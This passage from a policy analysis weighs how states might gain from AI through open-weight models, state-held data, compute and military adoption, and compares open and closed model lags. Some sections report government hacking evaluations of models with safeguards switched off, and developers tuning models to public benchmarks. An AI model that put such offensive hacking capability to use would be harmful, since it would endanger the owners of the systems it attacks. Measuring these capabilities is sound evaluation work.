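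Some of the economists' claims go beyond this evidence. In the VoxChina summary, they suggest that surveillance states may have an inherent advantage in data-intensive innovation, because monitoring the population also produces training data. This claim rests partly on a theoretical model of economic growth, and they stress the drawbacks. Spending on surveillance and innovation leaves less for consumption, and citizens who value privacy can end up worse off even as the economy grows faster. They also note that giving data to selected firms may discourage new competitors, which could slow the sector as a whole.

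### Surveillance that feeds itself

A small lead can grow if using a product generates data that leads to better products. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues looked for such a loop between Chinese policing and the facial-recognition industry. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests and political demands, with local police purchases. After unrest, police bought more facial-recognition systems and high-resolution cameras.

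The systems also seem to have worked as the police intended. Some weather makes unrest more likely, so the researchers compared places with similar weather. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

Firms that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, roughly five of them commercial. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, although very few of these firms exported at all. Firms without contracts were not harmed, and some may have benefited.

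This is good evidence that police demand can set off a cycle of purchases, cameras and new software. It is weaker evidence that data drive the cycle, because the contracts also bring money. The researchers found that police contracts led to 5.5 more commercial products than other government contracts in equally restive places. Once they controlled for firm size and contract value, the gap fell to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. They consider that control too strict, since money is one way a contract helps a firm, and the gap stayed significant in a version that used weather to predict unrest. But attributing the gap to data still requires separating the effect of the data from that of the money.

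Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions that don't shift the technological frontier much, and say that repression is not the main reason for the success of China's AI industry. They couldn't tell whether the boom in face recognition drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

### Data inside China's state enterprises

Besides the police, power grids, railways, mines, steelworks and telephone networks also generate records that outsiders can't collect, and in China the central government owns many of the companies that run them. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises 100 such companies, is trying to turn those records into training material under a programme called "AI+".

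*Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that central state-owned enterprises had developed more than 1,000 uses for AI by January, and that SASAC was preparing a dedicated AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. China Southern Power Grid, for example, uses AI to predict faults. In November, Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026) reported that SASAC had published about 100 high-value uses as benchmarks. Groups of companies in energy, transport, finance and low-carbon development had assembled more than 1,000 datasets, and state firms had built over 100 industry-specific models.

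These official figures count projects but don't measure how well they perform. The clearest measure of value comes from the steelmaker China Baowu, where an AI system that controls a furnace from loading the materials to removing the slag brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, or at most about $15 million. This modest saving is useful to a steelworks, but it doesn't show that the company has a model its foreign competitors couldn't build.

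The plan for the datasets themselves suggests that having data is only a first step. The National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which the agency drafted in April and issued in final form in June, defines a high-quality dataset as one that developers can use directly to train models. Reaching that standard takes cleaning, labelling and testing. The plan calls for experts in each industry to do more of the labelling, because a general worker can't interpret a sensor reading from a failing turbine. It also calls for government departments and state enterprises to start paying for data, so that a market can form.

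The same document makes the feedback loop official policy under the name "data flywheel". Practical uses show which data are needed, the data improve the models, and people's use of the improved models produces new data. As described, this closely matches the fourth step of the argument. No published results yet show how fast the loop runs, or whether it runs faster than the equivalent process at a private company with millions of users.

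Companies often hold data that would be useful to other companies, but few want to hand them over. China's proposed solution is the "trusted data space", a shared platform where organisations can store, exchange and use data under agreed safeguards. It can be combined with techniques for computing on data without revealing them. In April, China Mobile brought a hub of the data space for state enterprises into full operation in Chengdu (Ren, 2026, *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts*). The hub also provides computing power, so member companies can analyse data and train models in the same place.

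### Robots

Outside surveillance, the data argument looks most plausible in robotics. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but no comparable collection of data exists on machines gripping, lifting and walking, so someone has to record it with real robots or simulate it. A country with many factories whose owners can order them to help collect this data might therefore build a dataset that others would need years to match.

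In February 2026, China's central state enterprises formed a consortium for "embodied intelligence", AI that controls physical machines. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) lists high-quality datasets among the consortium's five priorities, along with valuable uses, core technologies, cooperation across the industry and links with finance. Its members also include private companies, universities and research institutes. The National Data Administration's plan calls for datasets on how robots perceive their surroundings, control their movements and interact with physical objects, with simulation to fill the gaps.

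It is too early to judge the consortium, and the programme around it is less exclusive than the argument requires. SASAC's AI platform, the Huanxin Community, is open-source. By February it had more than 4,700 models and 1,200 datasets, and it offered the public free use of 2,200 Chinese-made AI chips. The dataset plan also encourages leading companies to open their data to the rest of their industry. Sharing widely within China could help Chinese firms as a group, but each additional user makes it harder to keep data from foreign rivals.

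### The National Data Group

In October 2026 Beijing established the China National Data Group to develop and operate national data resources and supply datasets for AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang linked the company to seizing opportunities in AI and building new competitive advantages for the country, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (2026).

The ownership of China's National Data Group suggests which data it hopes to access. Stokols (2026), in *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团*, reports that SASAC holds 20% of the group's 30 billion yuan of capital, the three state telecoms operators hold 15% each, and the two grid companies hold 12.5% each. The remaining 10% belongs to the state developer of Xiong'an, the new city where the group has its headquarters.

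The group's creation may reflect confidence in the data route or disappointment with earlier efforts. Since 2015, Chinese cities have set up exchanges where organisations can trade data. A manager of the first, in Guizhou province, predicted 10 billion yuan of trade, but by 2019 the exchange handled about 5 million yuan a year. The Shanghai exchange handled 1.16 billion yuan in 2023, yet Stokols calls the volume of data on the exchanges paltry. Private firms can sell data to each other by ordinary contract, and they worry that listing it on an exchange would attract regulators or reveal trade secrets. State-owned banks and telecoms operators have had only limited involvement.

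The new group may have more success with data that its shareholders hold, but it isn't clear that it will favour particular firms. Zhang Xianghong, a member of an expert committee that advises the National Data Administration, told Yicai Global in *China Forms Data Resource Development Firm in Xiong’an New Area* (2026) that more companies would gain access to valuable data on easier terms. That would make the group more like a public utility than the private supplier to national champions described in the argument.

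### Does state ownership help?

This evidence doesn't settle whether a state-owned firm uses data better than a private one would. A proper test would compare similar state-owned and private firms that have the same data, and neither facial-recognition study does that. The evidence on the effect of ownership is indirect and mixed.

A state-owned grid company already has its data and doesn't need to win a contract to see them. The state, as its owner, can tell it to cooperate with a railway or a telephone company, and can accept a slow return. State firms also have ample funds. Zhong reports that central state enterprises spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, the fourth year in a row above 1 trillion. That figure covers every industry, though, and measures spending rather than inventions.

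However, a common owner has not made the companies share data freely. Li Jin, a researcher on Chinese enterprises whom Ren quotes, says they must continue to break down "data silos", and analysts told Xinhua that the new data group faces barriers to circulation, high data management costs and a shortage of good datasets. State ownership ought to solve these problems, but they persist after several years of effort.

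The state companies often bring in outside firms for the AI. CHN Energy developed a rapid test for coal quality with Hikvision, best known for surveillance cameras, and worked with Huawei to deploy the operating system it uses in its mines. The state company supplies the site, the data and the first order, and the technology company supplies much of the expertise. Beraja and colleagues found a similar arrangement productive in policing. If this is the better model, a government that wants to exploit its exclusive data needs to control who gets them but doesn't need to own the firms that do the work.

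## The case that computing power and military adoption decide the outcome

Supporters of both routes focus on the model itself, but a third group of analysts thinks computing power or military adoption matters more. Some stress computing power because even a free model needs machines to run it, and training its successor takes far more. Others stress how quickly armed forces adopt the technology. The two arguments often appear together, but they can lead to opposite predictions about the same country. A state with vast data centres and an army that is slow to change should do well if computing power decides the outcome and badly if adoption does.

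### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but most people who do can't run them. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). K3 came out eighteen months later with 2.8 trillion, more than four times as many. Most of K3's parameters take up four bits each, but some use a more precise format, and the full download is about 1.56 terabytes.

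According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the release notes from vLLM, a popular program for running models, K3 contains 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one token. This reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different 16, so the whole model has to stay in the fast memory of the machine's AI chips. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 20 H100s and leave almost no room for the text the model is working on.

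Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company that rents out chips, ran K3 on 32 H100s. The ready-made configurations in Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* use newer chips and need fewer of them. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), also recommends at least 64.

| Accelerator | Number for one copy of K3 | Status |
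|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | Worked in a cloud company's test |
| Nvidia H200 | 32 | Configuration from Nvidia |
| Nvidia GB200 | 16 | Minimum for this generation of chip |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | The model barely fits |
| Large linked systems | 64 or more | Recommended for efficiency |

The recommendation of 64 chips is for serving many users cheaply, since K3 runs more efficiently across a large group of chips with fast links. A state that wants a single working copy can run it on far fewer. Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if they run continuously. Moonshot's own service averaged $0.95 a task in July's tests, so an office with fewer than about 1,600 such tasks a day would pay less by using that service, but it would give up control over its documents.

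Almost any government can afford that, though a small company or an army battalion usually can't. But the cost grows with use, because each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once. Even Moonshot seems to have run short of compute. The newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says the shortage forced the company to pause new subscriptions after the launch.

Users with less hardware have to run smaller models, and Mozilla's report measures the loss in performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. On 1 September, K3 trailed the best closed model by three points. The best open model that Mozilla counted as fitting on one server scored 52.6, ten points below the top, and the best on a single chip scored 40, which was 23 points below. For a user with one chip, the shortage of hardware lowers performance far more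 than the choice of an open model does. This finding is more credible because Mozilla campaigns for open models and the finding weakens its case.

The ten-point loss depends on what counts as a server. K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s, so the owner of one can avoid most of the loss but has little memory left for serving many users. The single-chip result is harder to avoid. Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on one B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory. The B300 is still a data-centre chip, and a drone or field radio would need something much smaller.

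### Why the next model takes far more

Running K3 takes dozens of chips, but training a leading model takes far more. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that the American company xAI built a cluster of 200,000 chips to train Grok 4. The report, written for CNAS, makes the fullest case that compute decides who leads.

Egan accepts that capabilities spread. Better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, and published weights make copying faster. But the compute used to train notable new models doubles roughly every five and a half months. Suppose a laboratory trains the world's best model with 100 units of compute. If both trends hold for a year, a follower can match that model with about 35 units, but the newest model will take about 450. After two years the figures are about 12 and 2,100. A follower limited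 to 100 units can therefore reproduce the original model more easily each year, but falls further short of the compute needed for the newest one.

This calculation compares compute, not how useful the models are. A training run 13 times as large produces a better model, but not one that is 13 times better, and the difference may not matter for many tasks. Egan responds that the benefits compound. Laboratories use their best models before release to create training data and improve the next design. Those with more chips can run more experiments and get more out of a finished model by letting it "think" for longer or running more copies.

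The published cost of a training run understates the cost of developing the next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public, and the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. So a ministry with enough money for one big training run has only a fraction of what it needs to develop a frontier model.

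The same figures are encouraging for followers, because if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own outputs can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax does, but the difference nearly disappears without its Hailuo models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The question remains open because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

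Egan predicted in July 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen if technical trends held and export controls on chips kept tightening. A year later, Moonshot's K3 came close to the frontier. This casts some doubt on the forecast, though American security agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 partly on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Some researchers go further and treat compute as the measure of power itself. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal diagram in which a country's strength in AI depends on the total computing capacity it can use. Growth stalls when any necessary input, such as chips, electricity, water or skilled staff, runs short, so a state with too little electricity for its chips gains nothing from buying more.

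Clancy and Naugle assume the link between compute and national power, so their diagram isn't evidence for it. But the diagram does show a weakness in the compute strategy. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and Iran has targeted them with drones. If a state concentrates its AI in a few of them, an enemy has fewer targets to hit.

### Do states need the best hardware?

Supporters of open models reply that most work doesn't need a model like K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that businesses can keep expensive models for their hardest problems, and quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Much of a defence ministry's work is just as routine, and a model on one server may be enough for it. But a ten-point deficit might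 be decisive in cyber operations.

The other reply is that states can rent machines, as Hyperstack's customers do. Renting makes hardware affordable but brings back the dependence that open weights were supposed to end, because the data centre's owner can refuse service just as a model's developer can. A state worried about being cut off needs control of the chips as well as the weights.

### Which kinds of AI spread

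The adoption argument draws on the history of earlier technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), University of Pennsylvania political scientist Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, since it improves many kinds of equipment and is not itself a weapon. He then asks how fast such a technology spreads, because that determines how long the first user stays ahead.

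Whether a country can keep a military advantage in a technology depends mostly on the cost of the hardware, including the compute needed to train a system, and on whether the technology has commercial uses. Railways gave 19th-century armies a new way to move and mass troops, but companies built them everywhere to carry goods, so no country kept an advantage in them. Stealth aircraft are expensive and complex and have no civilian market, and very few countries have managed to copy them.

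Horowitz expects commercially driven AI to spread between countries, as railways did. The software that labels holiday photos does much the same job as the software the Pentagon's Project Maven developed to analyse drone video. Companies around the world have a reason to build such software, and some publish their tools, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015. Advanced armed forces would then have systems of similar quality, and might compete on numbers instead, for example with large swarms of cheap drones. If Horowitz is right, any qualitative edge will be brief, whichever route a state takes.

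Military-specific AI would be more like stealth technology. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no close civilian equivalent, since it has to withstand jamming, hacking and deliberate deception and work with classified equipment. Rivals would need to steal or reverse-engineer it, so the first state to field it could stay ahead for some time. Horowitz thought this would concentrate competition among leading military powers such as the United States, China and Russia.

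Horowitz was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task, and did not predict whether commercial or military-specific AI would matter more. General-purpose models have since moved many tasks into the commercial category, which strengthens the forecast of rapid spread. What remains military-specific now seems to be less the model than the data, the testing and the links to weapons and sensors.

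One of Horowitz's assumptions holds less well now. Horowitz writes that a finished algorithm needs dramatically less computing power than its training did, which suggests that cost is mainly a barrier to developers. K3 still needs relatively little computing power to run compared with its training. But newer models do much of their reasoning while they answer, so heavy use is now expensive too.

### Adoption capacity

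A technology that every state can buy may still benefit only some of them. According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, how an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The organisational change is large if a force has to redefine its main task or if its most prestigious members, such as fighter pilots in an air force, lose status. Costly innovations that fit existing habits favour rich powers, but innovations that disrupt those habits can change which powers are strongest, because the strongest force often has to change the most.

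The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example. The British navy invented it in 1918, but because that navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it saw carriers chiefly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval war. The idea was hard to copy even after everyone understood it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

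Similar things happened on land. In the mid-19th century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly. In 1940 the Germans, British and French all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans used them together more effectively.

These examples show that organisation can outweigh equipment, but not how often it does, since historians remember the upsets better than the wars that the better-equipped side won. It is also easy to say afterwards that the winner had more adoption capacity. Horowitz acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

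For AI, the theory at least makes predictions in advance. Project Maven should be easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone footage threatens nobody's career. Replacing piloted aircraft with autonomous ones should be hard. Horowitz points to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy passed over an advanced armed drone based on it and bought a tanker drone to refuel its piloted jets.

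### Ding on the rise of great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies the economies behind the armed forces that Horowitz examines. Ding told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that a country's rise depends on how well it adapts a general-purpose technology across many industries. He said this process is slow, which can leave early leaders too optimistic about their prospects. The usual explanation is instead that countries rise by dominating a new industry, such as cotton textiles in the early 19th century or chemicals later on.

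In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in the Industrial Revolution through the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation rather than through its famous cotton mills. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, concludes from Ding's book that governments should worry less about exclusive control of the frontier and more about training many engineers who can put a technology to use. On this view, no country can monopolise AI anyway.

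Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, use electricity as their main case to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but after long delays, and largely through the wider economy. They conclude that AI need not narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, and that a leading military with close ties to a strong civilian industry could extend its lead.

This conflicts with part of Horowitz's argument. Horowitz expects leading forces to struggle because they have the most invested in the old ways of fighting, while Ding and Dafoe expect a strong industrial base to help them overcome that difficulty. Both can be right, since an army's resistance to change may decide a war in the next few years, while the number of trained engineers shapes the balance of power over decades.

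### The fastest military wins

The Cipher Brief (2026), a national-security publication, called an American lead of a few months over Chinese open models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026, also declared that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly.

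Suppose state A has the best model today and needs three years to put it into use. State B gets an equally good model six months later but needs only two years. State B therefore fields its system in month 30, six months before state A. A lead in models hardly matters if it is shorter than the difference in adoption time.

The calculation works best for the first system that each state fields. Once state A has connected its networks, trained its staff and settled its rules, it may be able to swap in a newer model in weeks. Its six-month lead in models then matters again with every new release. Some uses also need little preparation. A small team of hackers can use a better model on the day it gets one, so a lead of a few months matters much more in cyber operations than in an armoured division.

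Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official who now works for the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, operational data and integration with command systems. He sees the main obstacle as turning a prototype into a system that people trust, which requires clean data, secure places to run the software and clear rules about who may decide what.

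Estes also warned that commercial AI suits office work better than war, and called for military systems designed from the start to cope with deception and broken communications. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that available models are good enough. If armed forces need purpose-built systems, the contest looks more like Horowitz's military-specific case, in which a technical lead can last.

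Countries rank differently by civilian AI adoption than by computing power. The United States has the most powerful AI companies but isn't the fastest to put AI to use. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranked the country 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% for Singapore and 54% for the United Arab Emirates. The index covers the wider economy and not soldiers, so it doesn't show which country has the stronger military.

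### Do open models or state firms speed adoption?

Supporters of the open route can use the adoption argument too. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops can't build them into weapons or sensors that must keep working when an enemy cuts the connection. Open weights avoid that restriction. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes their growing use partly to the ability to inspect, modify and control them, and Estes's list of obstacles includes secure deployment and auditability.

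A ministry that adopts an open model still has to clean its data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Carey reported that companies struggle to get open models into production. The open models closest to the frontier, such as K3, are also too big to run on equipment in the field, and those small enough to fit are well behind them. Open weights are therefore most useful for tasks that a smaller, less capable model can handle.

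The state-backed route also has a military argument in its favour. The Cipher Brief argues that Beijing can fold civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation, whereas Washington has to pass a bill first. An army that fields AI early also collects operational data early, which would feed the loop that supporters of exclusive data describe. Horowitz's history partly supports this view. Soviet central planning was good at adopting and perfecting existing technologies, but it made real innovation harder and never produced a successful carrier force.

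### What each argument predicts

If compute decides the outcome, states with few chips should fall further behind over several years, even though each old capability gets cheaper to copy. New open models near the frontier should run at scale in only a few countries, and the rest should rely on smaller models that trail by a wide margin. If a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute stayed close to them for several generations without copying their outputs, that would be strong evidence against the argument. So would a single-chip model that caught up with the best models.

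Horowitz's argument implies that military AI will spread unevenly. Tools with commercial equivalents, such as image recognition, translation and document search, should appear in many armed forces within a few years of one another, while software for managing whole battles should remain limited to a few. Within any one force, uses that leave the hierarchy intact should arrive before uses that threaten it, however good the technology is.

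The claim that the military that adopts AI fastest wins has a more demanding test. If it is true, armed forces with roughly equal models should get very different results, and some with older models should outperform rivals with newer ones. The claim would be weakened if military success closely followed scores on model tests, or if a force gained a large advantage soon after receiving a model that its enemy lacked. Ding's thesis is the hardest to check because it concerns the spread of skills through an economy over decades, so the wars of the 2020s provide little evidence for or against it.

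## How far open models trail the best closed models

The case for the open route depends heavily on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. In most measurements from 2026, the lag was between three and seven months. It varies with the skill tested and with what researchers count as catching up. One estimate from late November went as high as nine months, but it was a forecast.

### Months and points

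The research organisation Epoch AI has measured the gap several times with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The gap can be measured as a lag, which is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it, or as the difference between the best closed and best open scores on a given day.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that, since January 2023, open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points in score. Both gaps varied over that period, and in 2024 they closed for a while when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reopened that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering.

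Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a difference of 8 points. For each day, the researchers took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better than that model. The lag was the time since that date.

The two distances can give quite different impressions of the same model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. But GPT-5.4 was no longer the best model by then, since Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

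### Why eight points suggest more than four months

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point difference in May is equivalent to almost seven months of progress, and Epoch's confidence interval of 7 to 11 points is equivalent to between six and nine and a half months. The measured lag was shorter, at four months.

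Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because every ECI score has a margin of error, Epoch's researchers resampled the test results many times and recalculated the scores each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its best-estimate score was lower. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

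At the trend rate, the frontier rises about 7 points in six months, which leaves one point of the 8-point gap to explain. Jumps in closed models' scores account for that point. The first closed model to pass an open model's score usually scores somewhat higher, and that margin adds to the gap in points but not to the lag in months. A margin of one point would make the two measurements agree.

Six months is therefore the better estimate of the age of the closed model that the best open model matched in early 2026. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the noise in the scores.

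Faster progress at the frontier also means that open models can stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows. Non-reasoning models improved by only about 6 ECI points a year, so a four-month lag behind them represented 2 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag represents nearly 5.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap when it launched on 16 July, scoring 157.3 against 162.5 for Fable 5. That 5.2-point difference equals 4.4 months at the trend rate. K3 also launched 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model to score higher than it. K3's score may slightly overstate its capability. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the lag at four months at least and more likely six, partly because Moonshot had run K3 at maximum effort in its tests and partly because the model seemed better on benchmarks than in practical work.

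### Six estimates for one model

Several organisations examined GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, so it is a good test of how much the choice of measure matters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In hacking, it resembled Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of hacking test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking encryption or working out how a program operates from its finished code. The tasks range from problems for technically minded novices to problems for specialists with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months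 earlier at every level of difficulty.

The second kind is a simulated computer network that the model must break into by itself. One, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 successive steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning as easily as through poor hacking skills.

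Based on all these tests, AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

| Yardstick | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
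| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| ECI, strictly higher score (Epoch AI data) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

The last row is based on the first closed model with a higher score in Epoch's September data. The longest lag in the table is twice the shortest, even though every row uses the same open model. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on the chosen measure, which is usually an average. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, argues in the newsletter Interconnects that averages can hide one test on which a model does much worse. That test may be the only one that matters to a ministry that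 wants a model for one purpose.

### Public and private tests

Epoch gives two reasons why its May figure may be too low. One is that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. If a test's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data. Even a developer who removes them can repeatedly adjust the model until its public score improves, a practice that critics call "benchmaxing". The score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Epoch suspects that open-model developers do more of this, and Lambert reports many complaints of it about Qwen 3.5.

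A small amount of such tuning would noticeably shorten the measured lag. If it raised an open model's ECI score by 3 points more than it raised its closed rivals' scores, then with scores rising 14 points a year, the open model would appear about two and a half months closer to the frontier, and a true lag of six and a half months would look like four.

Open models lagged further behind on WeirdML, a private test, than on the indexes. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from late 2025, found that after 11 months open models still hadn't matched the advance OpenAI's o1 made on WeirdML. On Epoch's index, an open version of Qwen had passed o1 within about seven months. WeirdML is only one test, but a longer lag on a private test is what we would expect if open models were tuned to public benchmarks.

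Some of the gap on private tests may come from how testers run open models. They often use outside hosting companies to keep the secret questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. AISI used other companies' hosting for open models and didn't try to optimise their performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Private tests are still the better guide to work that a developer hasn't seen in advance, which includes most military work.

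### Models that developers hold back

Epoch's other reason is that the leading laboratories don't always release their strongest models, because of safety, commercial or competitive concerns. A model needs enough public test results to receive an ECI score, so the measured lag is the distance to the best public model. If a laboratory used a better model privately for three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the public frontier would be seven months behind that laboratory. No one outside the companies knows how much unreleased models add to the lag.

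The hidden part matters more to states than to ordinary customers, because a government may get access that the public doesn't. AISI, for example, had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict how long open models will take to repeat those jumps. Researchers can only measure such a lag after an open model has matched a closed one.

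The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI later tested K3 together. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison includes abilities that paying customers can't normally use. The first test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 averaged 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models reached the highest level, full control of the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 and GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

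The difference was smaller on "The Last Ones". K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. An attacker can make up for some of that unreliability by trying again. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, though, and the simulated network has no defenders.

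K3 was therefore closer to the frontier on general tests than in hacking, possibly because companies block requests for hacking help, which leaves rivals little of it to copy through distillation. Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability is consistent with this. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for 16 October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open model. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months in a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

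### The figures for late 2026

In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's results. According to Tom's Hardware, closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reached any given length about four months later.

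Mozilla also calculated that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. That is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, because growth rates from short runs of data often don't last. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* shows how such forecasts can fail. Across 18 tests, it found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but the gap had grown moderately on most other tests.

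On 3 December, the date in Doubleword's forecast, no open model was at the frontier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. These scores come from language-model researcher Sebastian Raschka's tracker of open releases, as summarised in Japanese in Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

Raschka uses the first version of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index throughout, because the company often changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index. The Progress Index uses item response theory, as Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* explains. This statistical method, also used for school examinations, jointly estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of those answering them. For each open model, Raschka finds the first public closed model with an equal or higher score and counts the days between the two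 releases.

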